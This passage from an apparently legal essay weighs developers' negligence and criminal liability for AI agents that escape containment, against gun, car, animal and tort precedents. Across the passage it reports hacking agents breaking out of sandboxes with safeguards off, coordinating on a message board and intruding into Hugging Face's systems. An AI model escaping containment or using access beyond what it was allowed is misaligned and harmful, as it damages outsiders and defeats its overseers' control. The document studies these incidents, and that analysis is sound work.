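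Prosecutors charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter, alleging that they had been grossly negligent in storing the gun or in failing to control their son. The parents argued that they had not caused the deaths, because Ethan's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Murray (2023), writing for a three-judge appeals court in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley*, rejected this argument. He accepted that another person's intentional crime usually breaks the chain, but only because such crimes are usually not reasonably foreseeable. Given what the Crumbleys knew that morning, a jury could find that Ethan's crime was reasonably foreseeable.

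Murray contrasted the Crumbleys' case with *People v. Rockwell* (1878), in which a man punched another to the ground and a horse then killed the victim by jumping on or kicking him. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed the man's conviction because he was not responsible for what the horse did. The Crumbleys had given their son the gun and refused to take him out of school, so his actions were closely tied to theirs. By this reasoning, a developer could not easily liken its agent to the horse, because the developer trained the agent, gave it a task and started it.

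The court, however, decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial, and Murray stressed the "unique facts". He distinguished *People v. Zak* (1990), where supplying a weapon and an opportunity had not been enough to make the supplier responsible for another person's killing.

In a separate opinion agreeing with the result in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley*, Riordan (2023) wrote that parents are not criminals merely because a troubled child can reach a car, a knife or a gun. He gave the most weight to the drawing, which suggested that Ethan was thinking of shooting someone. He also explained that prosecutors could reasonably charge the parents but not Hopkins, the counsellor, because Hopkins had seen the drawing but did not know that Ethan had easy access to a gun.

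In *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (2023), the Michigan Supreme Court refused an appeal. Separate juries then convicted both parents on all four counts, and each was sentenced to 10 to 15 years, according to Court TV's *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley’s convictions*. The trial judge denied them new trials in June 2025. In a further appeal, Jennifer Crumbley argues that she had no legal duty to control her son and prevent his crimes, according to CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*.

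Michigan courts do not always hold a person criminally liable for contributing to someone else's shooting. In *People v. Aiyash*, a petrol station clerk locked the door during an argument with a customer named McCray, who then shot a man inside. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2024) concluded that the shooting was not reasonably foreseeable and that the clerk was not criminally liable for the death.

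These cases suggest that a general awareness of danger is not enough. A developer that knows only that its model is good at hacking is like a parent who knows only that a moody teenager can reach a gun. An alert that agents have found a way through the barrier around them is much more like the drawing. OpenAI's staff received such an alert in June, although it pointed to an intrusion rather than a killing.

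### Makers, sellers and accomplices

The law treats someone who makes or sells a gun differently from someone who handles it. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Mexico's claim that American gun makers were partly to blame for violence by Mexican drug cartels. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers even though they knew some sold guns illegally to traffickers, and that the makers designed some guns to appeal to cartels.

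A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns, but not if the maker knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and that violation caused the harm. Mexico argued that gun makers had committed such violations by aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Mexico had not made a plausible case. An accomplice must want the crime to succeed and must act to help it succeed. Knowing that some dealers will break the law, and not doing more to stop them, is not enough.

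The 2005 law does not protect AI developers, but the Court's account of aiding and abetting applies beyond guns. That account would help a company that sells a coding agent knowing that some unidentified customers will use it to steal data. It would help much less if the company learned about a particular theft and gave the thief technical support to finish it.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, is pursuing a similar theory in a criminal investigation. He opened it a year after a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, to determine whether OpenAI was criminally responsible. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busier.

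Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as just as responsible as the person who commits it, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Uthmeier argued that if ChatGPT were a person, it "would be facing charges for murder". He subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm others or themselves and on reporting crime to the police, along with lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. OpenAI replied that the shooting was a tragedy for which it was not responsible (Fortune, 2026).

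Uthmeier's comparison has the same weakness as replacing "AI agent" with "employee" in the reports on Hugging Face, because it assumes a guilty mind that ChatGPT does not legally have. Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to intend that the crime take place. The subpoenaed policies might show that OpenAI handled threats badly, but it is hard to imagine one showing that the company wanted a shooting. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Uthmeier has acknowledged he is in "uncharted territory".

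The following month, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, says the criminal investigation was continuing. A civil claim of deception does not require him to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a killing.

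The Florida case is about what a customer did with a released product. In the July tests, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it resembled the armourer or the gun's owner more than the manufacturer. It therefore cannot rely on the argument that worked for Smith & Wesson. A theory of aiding and abetting would not help a prosecutor either, because there was no human criminal for OpenAI to help.

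### Applying the comparison to a developer

A company that tests its model on hacking exercises can hardly deny knowing that the model is dangerous. But an agent that gets into a stranger's network is more likely to copy files or use up computing power than to hurt anyone, whereas a bullet that hits somebody will probably wound or kill them. The manslaughter cases deal with carelessness that kills, so they are a poor guide to the right penalty for stolen code.

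Switching off safeguards looks like loading a gun, but it matters whether the gun was supposed to be loaded. The revolver on the *Rust* set was not supposed to contain a live round, and the prosecution argued that Gutierrez-Reed had not checked properly. The escapes of Anthropic's models involved a similar mistake, because people in both cases relied on a protection that was not there. The models' environments had been wrongly connected to the internet.

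OpenAI's test was more like a shooting range, where live ammunition is expected and people outside depend on the bank of earth behind the targets. The owner isn't careless just because the guns are loaded. But if he learned that bullets had been getting through the bank, he might repair it and reopen two days later, still with nothing else behind the targets. If another bullet then got through in a different place and hit a passer-by, a jury would want to know why he reopened so soon. OpenAI similarly restarted its cyber tests two days after taking the package server offline.

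Carelessness with a gun is easier to prove than carelessness in containing an AI system, because the rules for handling guns are settled. The film industry's safety bulletins, which studios and unions write together, bar live ammunition from sets. The Crumbleys' pistol came with a cable lock, a trigger lock and a pamphlet about young people and handguns. Rules for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, are only a few years old, and the companies have written many of them for themselves. That does not rule out a prosecution, since the film industry also wrote its own rules. But because there is so little experience of which precautions work, jurors may hesitate to call a particular omission a gross deviation from reasonable care.

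However, security engineers knew long before frontier models existed to check whether an isolated machine is really isolated, and not to let many users share one login. A developer that neglects these precautions is in much the same position as a gun owner who never checks the chamber. It would also struggle to call a rule unsettled if it had adopted that rule itself, so California's allegation that OpenAI broke its own safety policies could be important.

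Control is harder to compare. Michigan's injury offence requires the gun to be under the defendant's "immediate control", and OpenAI was not steering its agents when they entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, which lasted for days, while a shooter cannot stop a bullet after firing it. OpenAI did not stop them because nobody there noticed the attack, so a prosecutor would have to concentrate on why the company was not watching.

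A film set has one armourer, whose job is to make sure the guns are safe. Even so, prosecutors charged three people over *Rust*, including the assistant director, David Halls, who pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon. In a large AI company, different people may choose the task, switch off the safeguards, build the sandbox and read the alerts. Riordan's point about Hopkins suggests how a court might distinguish between them. Hopkins, the counsellor, knew about the drawing but not the gun, while the parents knew about both. If OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board in July, they are more like Hopkins, and the prosecutor has to find somebody who knew enough to recognise the danger.

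### Where the comparison breaks down

A gun cannot pick a target or get out of a locked safe by itself. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the sandbox and chose Hugging Face as a target, without anyone aiming them at it, even carelessly.

A man who fires a rifle towards a house can see what he might hit, while an engineer who starts thousands of agents may not know which company they will attack or how. This difference helps the defence in one way, because it would be unfair to treat starting an agent like pulling a trigger.

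A developer may need to take more care than a gun owner. A locked drawer is a reasonable precaution against a gun going off because a gun cannot open the drawer itself, but a barrier around a hacking agent has to hold even if the agent probes it thousands of times.

Dangerous animals are a better comparison than guns for this part of the problem. A dog can choose whom to bite and find a gap in a fence by itself, but a court can still hold its owner responsible, as Marjorie Knoller's conviction shows.

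## The comparison with a safety measure that failed

A developer accused of treating its agents like a carelessly handled gun can reply that it took a precaution. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, and in July 2026 they got out through a flaw nobody knew about. On this view, the company is more like a man who sets the safety catch on his rifle, not knowing that a worn part will let it fire anyway, than like one who cleans the rifle while it is loaded.

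The man who set the catch has a better defence, but it can still fail. He was careless if he had skipped every inspection for ten years and any gunsmith would have spotted the worn part. He was more than careless if the catch had slipped the month before and he kept using the gun. If he kept the gun loaded beside a child's bed, even a working catch was not enough, because the gun also needed to be in a locked cupboard. His fault therefore depends on whether he could have found the defect, whether he ignored a warning, and whether one barrier was enough for the danger.

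### A pistol that fires in its holster

Owners of the SIG Sauer P320, a pistol popular with American police, have brought more than a hundred lawsuits claiming that it fired when nobody meant it to. According to the Second Circuit's *Colwell v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (2026), one of them, Michael Colwell, a police sergeant in Troy, New York, testified that he had holstered his P320 during a training exercise and was reaching across his body for a practice taser when the pistol shot him in the leg. Reports from the time say he was still holstering it. Both sides agreed that a P320 cannot fire unless something presses the trigger, but they disagreed about what had pressed it and whether the design made that too easy.

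The pistol has two internal safeties. A catch called the sear holds back the spring-loaded striker, but the two parts overlap by only 0.04 inches. If the sear slips, a separate lock blocks the striker. James Tertin, a gunsmith who gave evidence for Colwell, found that moving the trigger less than a tenth of an inch, with 1.5 pounds of pressure, releases the lock. Colwell's pistol had no external safety, such as a thumb switch or a small tab in the trigger that the shooter must press first. Tertin thought SIG could have added either at little cost. SIG sold a version with a thumb switch, but the Troy police had not bought it.

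A trigger movement can defeat both internal safeties, so they protect less than two independent safeties would. If two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts and fail independently, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. If the same event defeats both, they will fail together once in 100 attempts, and the second barrier adds no protection. OpenAI's containment had a similar weakness, because each of its thousands of agents had a sandbox, but one package server stood between all of them and the internet.

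SIG knew about some of the dangers early. The *MHS Pistol Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (2017), a risk analysis of the Army's version of the P320, rated the risk of an object pressing the trigger as high, then lowered it to medium because of the trigger guard and the Army version's manual safety. It also recorded that the pistol had failed a customer's drop test. According to *XM17/XM18 MHS*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), the Army told SIG to correct the problem, and the pistol passed after SIG changed the trigger mechanism. In August 2017, SIG offered its other customers an upgrade and acknowledged that a drop beyond American safety standards might make the gun fire (Police Magazine, 2017).

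The risk analysis shows that somebody had thought of the hazard, but not that SIG considered the pistol unsafe, since a competent analysis of any pistol would list the same hazard. It is harder for SIG to explain why the analysis credited a manual safety with reducing the risk, because Colwell's pistol didn't have one. AI developers can make the same mistake if they plan a test with a model's classifiers off but rely on a risk assessment that assumes they are on.

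Juries have disagreed about the P320. In June 2024 a Georgia jury awarded Robert Lang $2.35 million for a thigh wound. It was the first jury to find SIG negligent over an unintended shot from a P320, and the trial judge upheld the award, according to NEPM's *Judge upholds $2.35M verdict against Sig Sauer over pistol shooting in Georgia* (2025). Riggall (2026) reported in *11th Circ. Notes Lack Of Info On Why Gun Fired* that the appeal judges seemed troubled that Lang could not explain how the gun had gone off. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

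In Philadelphia, George Abrahams was walking downstairs with a holstered P320 in his pocket when it fired. A jury awarded him $1 million in compensation and $10 million to punish SIG for reckless indifference to the rights of others. According to Security Management's *Pennsylvania Judge Vacates $10 Million Penalty Against SIG SAUER*, the trial judge struck out the $10 million in June 2025 without giving reasons, but left the finding of a defect in place. Abrahams's lawyer said he would appeal.

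Another jury found the pistol defective but awarded nothing to Jacques Desrosiers, a police officer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because he had unreasonably kept using a gun he knew to be dangerous, according to Bearing Arms' *Sig's Terrible 2025 Just Got Worse After Court Decision* (2025). SIG won outright in Maine in August 2026, when a jury rejected a detective's claims of defect and negligence, according to Simpson's *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer* (2026), and found the company's warnings adequate, according to Bangor Daily News (2026). Colwell won his case that November. SIG plans to appeal and says there was no credible evidence that anything but his finger pulled the trigger, according to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026). The company counts 26 dismissals or defence verdicts in P320 cases.

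Much of this litigation is about causation. Colwell's experts could not say what had touched the trigger, or whether an external safety would have stopped the pistol from firing. The Second Circuit agreed with the trial judge that their opinions on the cause were unreliable, but ruled that jurors could examine the pistol and holster and decide for themselves. The Third Circuit had reached the same result in an immigration agent's case in 2025. Judge Richard Sullivan dissented in Colwell's case because he thought the jury "could do little more than guess". The federal appeals court in Denver had earlier ruled for SIG in a similar case, according to Stempel (2026).

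A claimant suing an AI developer would likewise have to show that the missing barrier would probably have stopped this particular escape, not just that two barriers are generally safer than one. The evidence should be better than in the pistol cases, because agents leave logs, while nothing records what brushes against a trigger. Hugging Face would also avoid Desrosiers's difficulty, because it never chose to use the agents that attacked it.

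All these cases are civil. Even when jurors blamed SIG, they mostly found a defect or ordinary negligence. Only one finding came close to recklessness, and the financial penalty attached to it was removed within months.

### Ford's trial over the Pinto

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, protected by a light bumper and nine or ten inches of space. Ford's crash tests of prototypes had shown that the tank could rupture in a collision at about 20 miles an hour, and fixing the design would have cost a few dollars a car. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for Richard Grimshaw, who had been severely burned in a Pinto fire when he was 13. The court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Ford's managers had knowingly exposed customers to the danger to save money.

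In the Indiana criminal case, by contrast, the jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in March 1980, and no executive stood trial. The case arose from a crash on 10 August 1978, when a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind and three teenagers died in the fire. Ford had announced a recall two months earlier, but the car's owners had not yet received a notice. The law the prosecution relied on had taken effect only that July, so jurors had to decide whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars in the 41 days before the crash. The judge also kept most of Ford's internal documents out of evidence. Ford's lawyers argued that the van was travelling so much faster than the Pinto that any small car's tank would have burst, and that Ford was carrying out the recall as fast as it could.

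Jurors were judging how Ford responded during a period of about six weeks, while the recall was under way, so the acquittal doesn't establish that a company can knowingly sell a car with a weak fuel tank and escape punishment.

A court might examine OpenAI's conduct over an even shorter period, the two days between taking the package server offline and restarting its cyber tests. Like Ford, OpenAI could say that it was dealing with the problem, and it had finished its repairs. But Ford could not switch off more than a million cars that belonged to other people, whereas OpenAI could have left its own tests off until somebody had worked out what the agents had been doing.

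### The disabled brakes in Uber's test car

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the closest of these cases to an AI laboratory's test. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever its own computer was driving and relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, but its system was not designed to alert her, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Uber also kept its own system from braking hard in an emergency. It told investigators this was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash*, 2018). About 1.3 seconds before the impact, the self-driving system determined that the car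 needed to brake. An engineer, Dr Humphreys, estimated that braking then could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 miles an hour, giving Herzberg a better chance of surviving (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*).

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the system, and that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks contributed. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving programme, had warned colleagues by email that the cars were routinely having accidents.

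In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case announced she had found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which is a higher level of fault than negligence, but it carries a lighter penalty than negligent homicide because it does not have to involve a death.

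Uber had a real reason to disable automatic braking. A test car that stops suddenly for a plastic bag can cause an accident, and two braking systems may interfere with each other. OpenAI also had a real reason to switch off its classifiers. But whoever removes one protection has to consider whether the remaining one is enough on its own. Uber was relying on a person to watch an empty road for hours, which people are bad at, and OpenAI on a server that its agents had already taken over once.

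Prosecutors might find it harder to focus on one employee in OpenAI's case. Nobody has identified an engineer whose only job was to watch the agents but was looking at her phone instead. The nearest equivalents are the on-call staff who advised in June that the run did not have to stop, but they had looked into the alert.

### The tiger's cage

Jack Nelson, who heads information security at the software company Ivanti and is also one of its senior lawyers, told Tucker that if a tiger gets out of a cage with no lock, its owner is responsible because he knew what it could do, even though he did not intend the escape. Nelson added that he was not sure he would go so far as to call the models "tigers without locks".

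His image of the tiger supports the comparison with careless gun handling. The tiger's owner knows the danger, skips an obvious precaution and wants no one hurt, much like the man who cleans a loaded rifle. The image would support the comparison with a failed safety measure only if the cage had a lock that broke. In an American civil claim, the lock might not matter, since the keeper of a wild animal is usually strictly liable for the harm it does.

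Nelson's tiger comparison fits Anthropic's escapes, from environments wrongly left open to the internet, better than OpenAI's. Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration" for its model's intrusion. At both Anthropic and Meta, people seem to have believed that the model was contained, which makes them less blameworthy than a developer who never tried to contain one, but a claimant would ask why nobody had tested the containment. OpenAI did have a barrier in place, but its model had already got through the same one in June.

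Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argued that OpenAI's models escaped because "someone left the door open". Four weeks later, OpenAI published its technical report, which attributed the July escape to another unknown flaw in the server. On that account, a barrier was in place but was flawed. The security specialist Dan Guido, whom Klonick quotes, was closer when he called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

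Klonick also complained that OpenAI had turned an apology into an advertisement by presenting the escape as proof of how capable its models were. That presentation helps OpenAI argue that nobody could have found the flaw in advance, but it is risky in court because a plaintiff can ask why a company with such capable models relied on a single server to contain them.

### Three developers

Suppose three companies each set 5,000 agents to work on hacking exercises with their safeguards off. At each company, one agent gets out, breaks into the computers that dispatch a city's ambulances and overloads them. In each case, a man having a heart attack dies because his ambulance comes 40 minutes late. Assume that a prosecutor can prove a substantial risk of death and the only dispute is about the care each company took.

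Company A ran the agents on ordinary office computers with an open internet connection. This was negligent, and a civil court would readily find so. A jury could also find criminal negligence, because cutting the connection was easy and the agents' task was to break into computer systems. Recklessness depends on whether A's staff thought about the risk. If an engineer asked whether to disconnect the machines and her manager told her there was no time, the manager was reckless. If neither of them considered the risk, neither was reckless, although jurors may not believe that a team studying hacking never thought about the internet connection.

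Company B built a sandbox with two barriers from different suppliers and paid outside specialists to attack it for two weeks. Its staff watched the alerts day and night. The agent escaped through a processor defect that even the chip's manufacturer did not know about, and B shut it down within minutes, but too late to save the man. B was probably not negligent, let alone criminally negligent, so the man's family would get nothing from B in a negligence claim. B was not reckless either. Its engineers knew that any sandbox can fail, but they had reduced the risk as far as they reasonably could and had a good reason for running the test.

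B's defence would be weaker if it had used only one barrier. The flaw would still have been impossible to find, but everybody in computer security knows that software and chips contain flaws nobody has found yet. A claimant could accept that B was blameless for missing this flaw and still argue that B should have planned for undiscovered flaws.

Company C used the same containment as B, but its agents had escaped three times in the previous two months. Each time, C closed the hole they had used and restarted the test. A civil court would very likely find C negligent, because the escapes had shown that containment could pass the specialists' tests and still fail to hold these agents. If the manager who restarted the test knew about the escapes and understood what they meant, a jury could find her reckless, which would also satisfy any requirement of criminal negligence. If she had received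 the incident reports but not read them, a finding of criminal negligence would be more realistic.

C may therefore be guilty of a more serious crime than A, even though its containment was far better. This seems fair given what C's manager knew. She had watched the danger occur three times, while A's staff may only have been thoughtless. C could improve its position by changing something substantial after each escape, for example by running 50 agents instead of 5,000 or by adding a third barrier. Closing one hole at a time would help its case less when the agents keep finding new ones.

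OpenAI falls between B and C. It repaired its server before restarting, but it had seen enough in May and June to doubt that the server would hold. Based on the public evidence, it is closer to C on ordinary negligence. Whether it was reckless is less clear, because that depends on how much the people who restarted the tests knew.

### Safeguards off and a sandbox in place

A company that switches off a model's safety classifiers and relies on a sandbox to contain it has deliberately made the model more dangerous, like someone who loads a gun and relies on the safety catch. The company's lawyers will want to focus on the sandbox and the victim's lawyers on the decision to switch off the classifiers. A court should consider the two together, because that decision determines how good the sandbox has to be. Relying on a single barrier may be reasonable for a model that refuses to hack but careless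 for the same model once it no longer refuses.

OpenAI's first escapes in May are more like the failure of a safety measure. By July the company had received several warnings, so its decision to keep relying on the same server looks more like careless handling.

| | Careless handling of a gun | Failed safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Main feature | Somebody skips an easy precaution with a thing known to be dangerous | Somebody takes a precaution, and it does not hold |
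| Decisive evidence | What the person knew of the danger, and how little effort a check would have taken | Test results, earlier failures, and whether there was a second barrier |
| Likely result | Ordinary negligence; criminal negligence if the lapse was gross and a crime covers the harm | No fault if nobody could have found the flaw and the barriers suited the danger; negligence or recklessness if the company ignored warnings |
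| OpenAI, July 2026 | It switched off the classifiers and restarted its tests two days after taking the server offline | It had isolated the agents and closed the known routes, and they found another unknown flaw |
| Anthropic's escapes | The environments were open to the internet, which a routine check could have revealed | A weaker fit: the environments should have been sealed, but there may have been no barrier to fail |
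| Any test with safeguards off and a sandbox in place | The company knowingly makes the model more dangerous | The sandbox has to do the work of the missing safeguards as well as its own |

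## Deciding whether the harm was foreseeable

Whether a court finds the harm foreseeable will probably depend on how it describes the harm. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so OpenAI will probably win if the court asks whether it should have foreseen that flaw. It will probably lose if the court asks more broadly whether it should have foreseen that agents assigned hacking exercises might get into somebody else's computers.

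Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. A negligence claimant must show foreseeability to establish duty, breach and proximate cause, the requirement that the loss be closely enough connected to the carelessness for the defendant to be liable. Criminal courts can be stricter about what must be foreseeable. Under *Rose*, for example, an English manslaughter prosecutor must prove an obvious risk of death, so a company may have to pay damages for a death without being guilty of manslaughter.

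### How generally to describe the harm

Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of letting an agent out, and an escaped agent will enter one of 1,000 companies, each equally likely. The chance that it enters some company is 20 per cent, but the chance for any particular company is only 1 in 5,000. If courts used the lower figure, hardly any victim could win, because harm to each one was so unlikely. A driver who speeds down a crowded street can't excuse himself by saying he was unlikely to hit that particular pedestrian.

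The harm can also be described too broadly. Anyone testing software can foresee that something will go wrong, and a court that accepted this as enough would come close to imposing strict liability.

In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), English judges disagreed about whether an accident was foreseeable because they described it differently. A council had left a rotting boat on the grass beside a block of flats. Justin Jolley, who was 14, and a friend decided to repair it and propped it up with a car jack. The boat fell on Jolley and broke his back. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen children climbing on the boat and falling through the planks, but not teenagers jacking it up, so Jolley lost. The House of Lords ruled for him because the council should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. Lord Hoffmann added that nobody should underestimate children's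 ingenuity in finding unexpected ways to do mischief, a remark that applies even more to AI agents trained to find unknown flaws.

A sensible description is just specific enough for the defendant to know what precaution to take. OpenAI would have needed to know the exact flaw to repair it, but not to put a second barrier behind the package server or have somebody watch the agents' traffic. For those precautions, it only needed to foresee that agents working on hacking exercises might get past the network controls and enter outsiders' computers.

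### The people in danger

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man who was jumping onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. It was wrapped in newspaper, with no sign that it contained fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have been careless towards the man and his package, but nobody could have foreseen any danger to a woman standing so far away. The railway had therefore breached no duty to her.

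Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to create unreasonable risks. For him, the issue was whether the injury was too remote from the careless act, and he considered that a matter of practical judgment.

Hugging Face could win under either approach. A model that is good at hacking and has its classifiers switched off looks dangerous, unlike the parcel in *Palsgraf*. An escaped agent can reach practically any connected computer, however distant, so it endangers practically everyone who has one. Hugging Face was also a more likely target than most, because it stores the models and datasets that AI developers use in tests.

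*Palsgraf* could matter more for people further from the intrusion. A small company might store its product's model on Hugging Face and lose a week's sales while Hugging Face rebuilds its machines. OpenAI could foresee that a break-in would inconvenience the victim's customers, but a court may hesitate to make OpenAI pay everyone who depended on the victim.

### The kind of harm and the way it came about

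In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. It drifted to a wharf where the owner, Morts Dock, had men welding. Molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, ruled that the operators did not have to pay for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

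The owners of two other ships also sued over the fire, and in 1966 the Privy Council ruled in their favour. The owners had better evidence than Morts Dock that a ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. Morts Dock had been reluctant to argue that the danger was foreseeable, because its own men had been doing the welding. The judges also said that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk if there is no good reason to run it.

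Two victims of the same escaped agent could also get different results, depending on what each can prove about the developer's knowledge. A claimant who obtains OpenAI's alert logs and staff messages will have a much better case than one with only the published reports.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a foreseeable kind of harm happened in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it, and went for tea. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the workers could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

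OpenAI's agents got out through an unknown flaw, organised themselves on a message board and used a stranger's cloud account as a base. Nobody could have predicted all of that, but under *Hughes* that wouldn't matter, because the harm consisted of stolen credentials, copied code and a clean-up bill, the usual results of hacking.

*The Wagon Mound* would help a developer more if an agent caused a different kind of damage. Suppose an agent breaks into a warehouse company's network to use its computing power. The extra load crashes the program that controls the refrigerators, and $3 million of vaccines spoil. The developer would argue that it could foresee harm to data but not to medicine. The warehouse company would reply that computers control so much machinery that physical damage is an ordinary result of overloading them. The warehouse company has the better argument, at least if the developer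 knew its agents tended to look for extra computing power.

American lawyers often reach the same result using section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on accidental injury. The section limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one example, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's young daughter, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because she might have shot somebody, not because the gun was heavy, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

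If a developer is careless because it tests hacking agents behind a single barrier, the relevant risk is that the agents will enter other people's systems. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face clearly falls within that risk. But suppose the same test draws so much electricity that it cuts the power to the office next door. The neighbour could not base a claim on the missing barrier, because a second barrier would not have prevented the power cut. The Restatement's commentary accepts that some cases allow more than one plausible description of the risk, and leaves those cases to the jury's common sense.

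### Things that escape

English law has a special rule, from *Rylands v Fletcher*, for people who keep dangerous things on their land. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a post on the barristers' UK Human Rights Blog, applies it to OpenAI's agents. Around 1860, Rylands had a reservoir dug to supply his cotton mill. The diggers found five blocked mineshafts in the reservoir bed. Nobody knew that the shafts had been badly filled or that they led to Fletcher's coal mine. Water got into the mine in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close it.

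Fletcher eventually won in the House of Lords, even though Rylands himself had not known about the connection. Under the rule, a person who brings onto his land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage that naturally follows from its escape.

In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords narrowed the rule. For years, workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of a solvent, which seeped through the concrete floor and travelled underground to a borehole more than a mile away. The water company that owned the borehole had to find another supply. It lost its case because nobody at the tannery could have foreseen at the time that the spills would contaminate the water. Under the narrowed rule, a defendant can be liable without having been careless, but only for a kind of damage that was foreseeable.

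UK Human Rights Blog points out that an escaped hacking agent fits very well the description in Rylands v Fletcher of something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". The tannery in Cambridge Water avoided liability because it could not have foreseen the pollution it caused. OpenAI would find it hard to make the same argument, because people expect a hacking agent to hack. But English judges now confine the Rylands rule to isolated escapes from land, and the blog doubts that they would extend it to AI when ordinary negligence can deal with most such incidents.

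The blog also suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have known about the flaw, just as Rylands did not know where the mineshafts led. That defence is stronger for May than for July, because by July OpenAI had already had one incident and had carried on after fixing only the flaw that caused it.

*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) involved people who, unlike water in a reservoir, could look for a way out. Seven boys from a borstal, a detention centre for young offenders, were working on an island in Poole Harbour, supervised by three officers. One night the officers went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable to the damaged yacht's owner. Lord Reid thought that when a person's deliberate act comes between the carelessness and the damage, the act must have been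 very likely, not just possible, for liability to follow. He readily found that it was, because boys escaping from an island were bound to take a boat.

An agent trained to finish its task is in a similar position once it gets past its containment. If the task is hacking and the agent is stuck, breaking into something that might help is an obvious next step. The comparison is weaker on who can sue. Lord Diplock would have limited the duty to people with property near the place the boys escaped from, but physical distance does not limit which computers an agent can reach over the internet.

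### What courts have decided about software and AI

As of early December 2026, no American or English court had ruled on an AI agent that escaped from a developer's test. California's case against OpenAI had not reached such a ruling, and according to UK Human Rights Blog, there is no known English case about anyone unintentionally getting into a victim's database. But courts have considered what people should have known about other kinds of software.

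In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when a program made trades while nobody at the company using it was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 a technical fault cut the exchange's software off from outside market prices, and B2C2's trading program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, to other customers for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not expected the other side to trade by mistake, so Quoine lost.

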